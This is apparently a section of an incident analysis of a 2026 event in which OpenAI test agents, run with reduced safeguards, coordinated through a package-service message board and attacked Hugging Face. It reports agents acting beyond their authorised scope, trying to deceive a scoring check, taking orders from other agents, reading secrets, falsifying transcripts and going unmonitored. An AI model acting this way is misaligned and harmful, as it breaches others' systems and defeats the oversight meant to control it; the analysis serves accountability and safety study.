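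The agents kept going because they misunderstood the scoring. Within hours of starting the July board, they had worked out how to compute the correct flags from public information. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags, but the agents had read in the task instructions that other approaches would fail, and the published ExploitGym paper describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that OpenAI ran this check, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the whole effort could not have improved their scores. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they might have cheated on the test and left Hugging Face alone, though no published experiment has tested this.

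The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Greenblatt and the METR researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that about 60 were primarily interested in the scorer, while about 30 were after solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the reviewers had little time to check its work.

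The package service acted as a memory, though nobody had designed it to. In about five days, agents used the July board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Most of these agents had been doing other things until then, so the timing is good evidence that the messages affected participation.

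A later episode shows how long such a memory can last. On 19 July, agents running a third model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents were targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure, so they played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many agents used the same login for the package service, and both the first message board and the June compromise depended on this shared credential. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and the second board, in July, needed no login, so the credential did not cause that board by the but-for test. It could still have contributed indirectly, because it made the first board possible, and that board was available while the research model was in training.

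Finally, the agents needed a way into Hugging Face. The 14 user credentials were in a public dataset, and Hugging Face's software for processing datasets had undiscovered flaws. The agents also used an exposed account on a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and a poorly protected application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud provider. Removing the 14 credentials might not have prevented the attack, because agents in an earlier training run had found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Either set could have been sufficient, as with the two forgeries in the refund case.

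### What GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% means

About 1,200 agents took part in the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt and the METR researchers estimate that roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages count agents and don't measure how much each model's agents did. The behaviour was not unique to an experimental model, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale, although these agents ran it with its usual safeguards reduced.

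The shares don't show how likely each model was to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many of the tens of thousands of agents it launched used each model. If it launched 19 agents with the research model for every one with GPT-5.6 Sol, agents with either model joined the attack at the same rate. If it launched equal numbers, agents with the research model were 19 times as likely to join.

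A search of the transcripts for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 running the research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 700 attackers, 95% ran the research model and 5% ran Sol, so about 62% of the first group and 29% of the second went on to attack. Among agents that had found the board, those running the research model therefore seem to have joined the attack about twice as often as those running Sol. But the two groups may have had different tasks, budgets and start times, and an agent that finished on 9 July had no attack to join.

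Counting agents also gives each one equal weight. Agents running the research model carried out the main chain of intrusion, and one of them issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents did less but still caused damage. One repeated a successful exploit against another Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset.

Even with perfect figures, investigators would need replays under changed conditions to learn how much the operating conditions mattered. OpenAI has published one experiment of this kind. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's public products.

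This is the best available evidence that operating conditions mattered a great deal, but it is preliminary. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and its technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's software in one passage and to Codex's in another. The software and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The reviewers could not run such a test on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

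### Under whose authority the agents acted

The instructions allowed each agent to attack one assigned target through one specified flaw. OpenAI had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so it could not have delegated any to the agents. The credentials worked because they belonged to real users, but those users had not delegated any authority to the agents either. The agents therefore had permission without authority, as the refund agent did.

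The agents often acknowledged the limit in their reasoning. One transcript contains the line "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents declined to take part. Most of the others noted that the attack was out of scope and then gave a reason to continue, such as that the task was impossible and other agents were already attacking. Vague instructions are therefore a poor explanation for the attack.

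Authority also seemed to come from the agents themselves. They assigned work to each other, claimed ownership of shared files, and posted holds and vetoes. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Under the intersection rule, such a message adds no authority.

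After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures could show which agent had sent an order, but not whether it had the authority to give it.

A lack of authority doesn't settle whether anyone committed a crime. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who pointed out that the offence requires hacking "knowingly" and that the law on hacking by AI is unclear. What OpenAI's staff knew before 11 July could therefore matter in court. The published warnings were about agents inside OpenAI's own network, so they do not establish that staff knew the agents would attack another company.

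### Who decided the operating conditions

Five decisions stand out in the public accounts.

| Decision | Published reason | Connection to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests with reduced safeguards | To measure the models' full abilities | Strong: production software and prompts cut compromises sharply in a later test |
| Give agents access to the package service | Tasks need software, and an internal service avoids direct contact with public sites | Strong: it became the main route to the internet |
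| Use one credential for many agents | To let agents install packages, but no reason for sharing one | Strong in May and June, indirect at most in July |
| Leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored in these tests | Earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding | Probable: OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Resume the tests on 7 July | OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about | Strong: the attack grew out of the tests that followed |

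The company had a good reason to reduce the safeguards. A model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test, and the company would then underestimate what the model can do. But this justifies removing only the safeguards that would interfere with the measurement. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't lower the agent's score, so the decision to leave these tests unmonitored needs a separate justification.

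OpenAI's claim about its monitor also needs caution because it refers to the current system, and OpenAI used hindsight to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse. An alert would have helped only if someone acted on it, and on 27 June people received an alert and let the test continue.

Under the stopping rule for tracing decisions, the decision to resume deserves the most attention. It changed the harm, and whoever approved it had the power to refuse. It is less clear whether they had the information. Responders knew by 5 July that agents had gained administrator access, which was already a serious warning. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but agents could still leave messages in folder names. Someone who knew about the first board would have had reason to check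 for that.

On-call staff at OpenAI had identified the board eight days earlier, and an internal team had noticed it in late May. But OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. Under the rule, the search therefore moves from those leaders to whoever should have passed the information on. OpenAI has not said who that was, or whether it was anyone's job.

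### Who could have stopped it

The next table applies the five conditions for an intervention point to four moments. Each time listed is the interval between that moment and 11 July, when agents first read secrets from a Hugging Face server.

| Condition | Late May observation | 27 June alert | 5 July response | 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Yes | Partly: leaders did not know about the board | Yes, about OpenAI's own systems |
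| Understanding | Doubtful | Partly | Partly | Partly: the link to Hugging Face came a day later |
| Authority | Not public | Not public | Yes | Yes |
| Means | Not public | Not public | Yes | Yes |
| Time | About 46 days | 14 days | 6 days | Eight days too late |

The team in late May had the most time to respond. OpenAI says that nobody yet understood the broader implications of the message board. That is believable for a few notes about missing files, but less so for the internet access, because an agent that reaches the internet when its task forbids it has plainly bypassed a restriction. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter article from the same day says they "should have".

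The advice of 27 June is the hardest to explain. Responders traced the alert about agents scanning the internal network to the right test, and recognised that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. But OpenAI gives no reason for letting the test continue. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so an alert during one looks normal.

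The on-call staff gave advice, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether they could have stopped the test themselves, so blaming them could put them in the moral crumple zone. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and building a tool to halt tests by type. Both measures suggest that in June the authority to stop a test was unclear and the tools for doing so were weak.

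Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI halted some tests after the outage in July, and the attack came from agents it launched after the restart. A stop on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also used the time to close the routes that agents found on 8 July.

By 19 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but not too late to protect OpenAI. The alert fired at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage system (logged at 14:43) and took full control of a machine (at 15:59). OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its reasoning monitors is false. If that rule had covered this alert, and someone had received the alert at once, responders would have paused the tests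 at about 12:33, before either event.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together, including all eleven that the reviewers' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. This was the largest interruption of the attack, and it may not have been anyone's decision. The reviewers think an outside process probably ended the agents, but they don't know which process. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

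Timing was also a problem for Hugging Face, because the attack began on a Saturday. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

None of the agents warned anyone, though they could have. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which the agent's reasoning included the idea of alerting a person. In one of these, the agent noted that there was no user to tell. A clear reporting channel might have helped, but it would be unwise to rely on one when so few agents considered making a report.

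### How the companies connected their investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had worked out that an autonomous system of agents was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model powered the agents, and suggests either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. In fact, the models' developer had reduced the safeguards itself for a test.

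OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but it did so as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The alert of 19 July didn't reveal the connection either, because it concerned OpenAI's own package service. Investigators then found that agents had been storing files in the Organization 1 account. On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

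Three matches followed:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared there too.

The credentials alone would have been inconclusive, since two unrelated attackers can find the same leaked login. The hostname was much stronger evidence, because it belonged to OpenAI. The account connected the activity on both sides. Together, the three made a good case without a planted signal.

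The connection between the two inquiries still depended partly on luck. OpenAI's investigators preserved the files before removing them from public view, and they told Hugging Face about the credentials. If they had just deleted the files, the inquiries might have stayed separate for longer. Hugging Face's evidence contained a hostname that pointed to OpenAI, but neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed it or whether anyone there recognised it.

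### What the public record leaves out

The independent review is strongest on what the agents did. The reviewers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely agent. This is impressive, given that agents chose their own names and some had falsified parts of their transcripts.

The review was limited, however. The reviewers spent six days on site, and OpenAI restricted the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, how effective the safeguards were or how the company responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

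Because there was so much material, the reviewers also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The reviewers found errors in the model's work, and although they noticed no specific case of lying, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Independent evidence therefore covers the cause of the attack fairly well, and the agents' lack of authority to some extent. On who decided the operating conditions and who could have stopped the agents, the public has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it hasn't specified whether those included the decisions of its own staff. As of late August 2026, the published accounts did not explain:

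- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what they knew
- why on-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June
- what the internal team did with its observation in late May
- why many agents shared one credential
- what stopped so many agents on 12 July.

None of the accounts identifies an individual decision-maker. Knowing their roles would be enough, but terms such as "an internal team" and "leaders" are too vague to identify them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may later fill some of these gaps.

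### Two summaries of the incident

A model-centred summary might read: "Two OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in order to cheat." This is accurate and resembles the early news coverage. According to Straight Arrow, one headline said OpenAI's models "broke out" of their training environment, and another said its technology had "acted on its own". OpenAI's first account was more informative, since it mentioned the reduced safeguards and the package service, but not the message board or any warning before July.

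| Question | Model-centred summary | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the action? | Two models tried to cheat on a test | A persistent model, tasks it couldn't solve, a false assumption about scoring, a shared service and exposed accounts |
| Under whose authority did the agents act? | No answer | Nobody's: the credentials worked, and the agents took orders from each other |
| Who decided the operating conditions? | No answer | People at OpenAI made at least five relevant decisions, but their roles are not public |
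| Who could have interrupted the action? | No answer | OpenAI staff had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |

The two versions also lead to different fixes. The short version suggests retraining or withdrawing the models. OpenAI did lock away the research model, which was sensible because so many of the attacking agents ran it. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also taken part, and on 19 July a third model's agents regained administrator access with keys that other agents had left behind. To deal with that, OpenAI had to remove the package service from its test environment.
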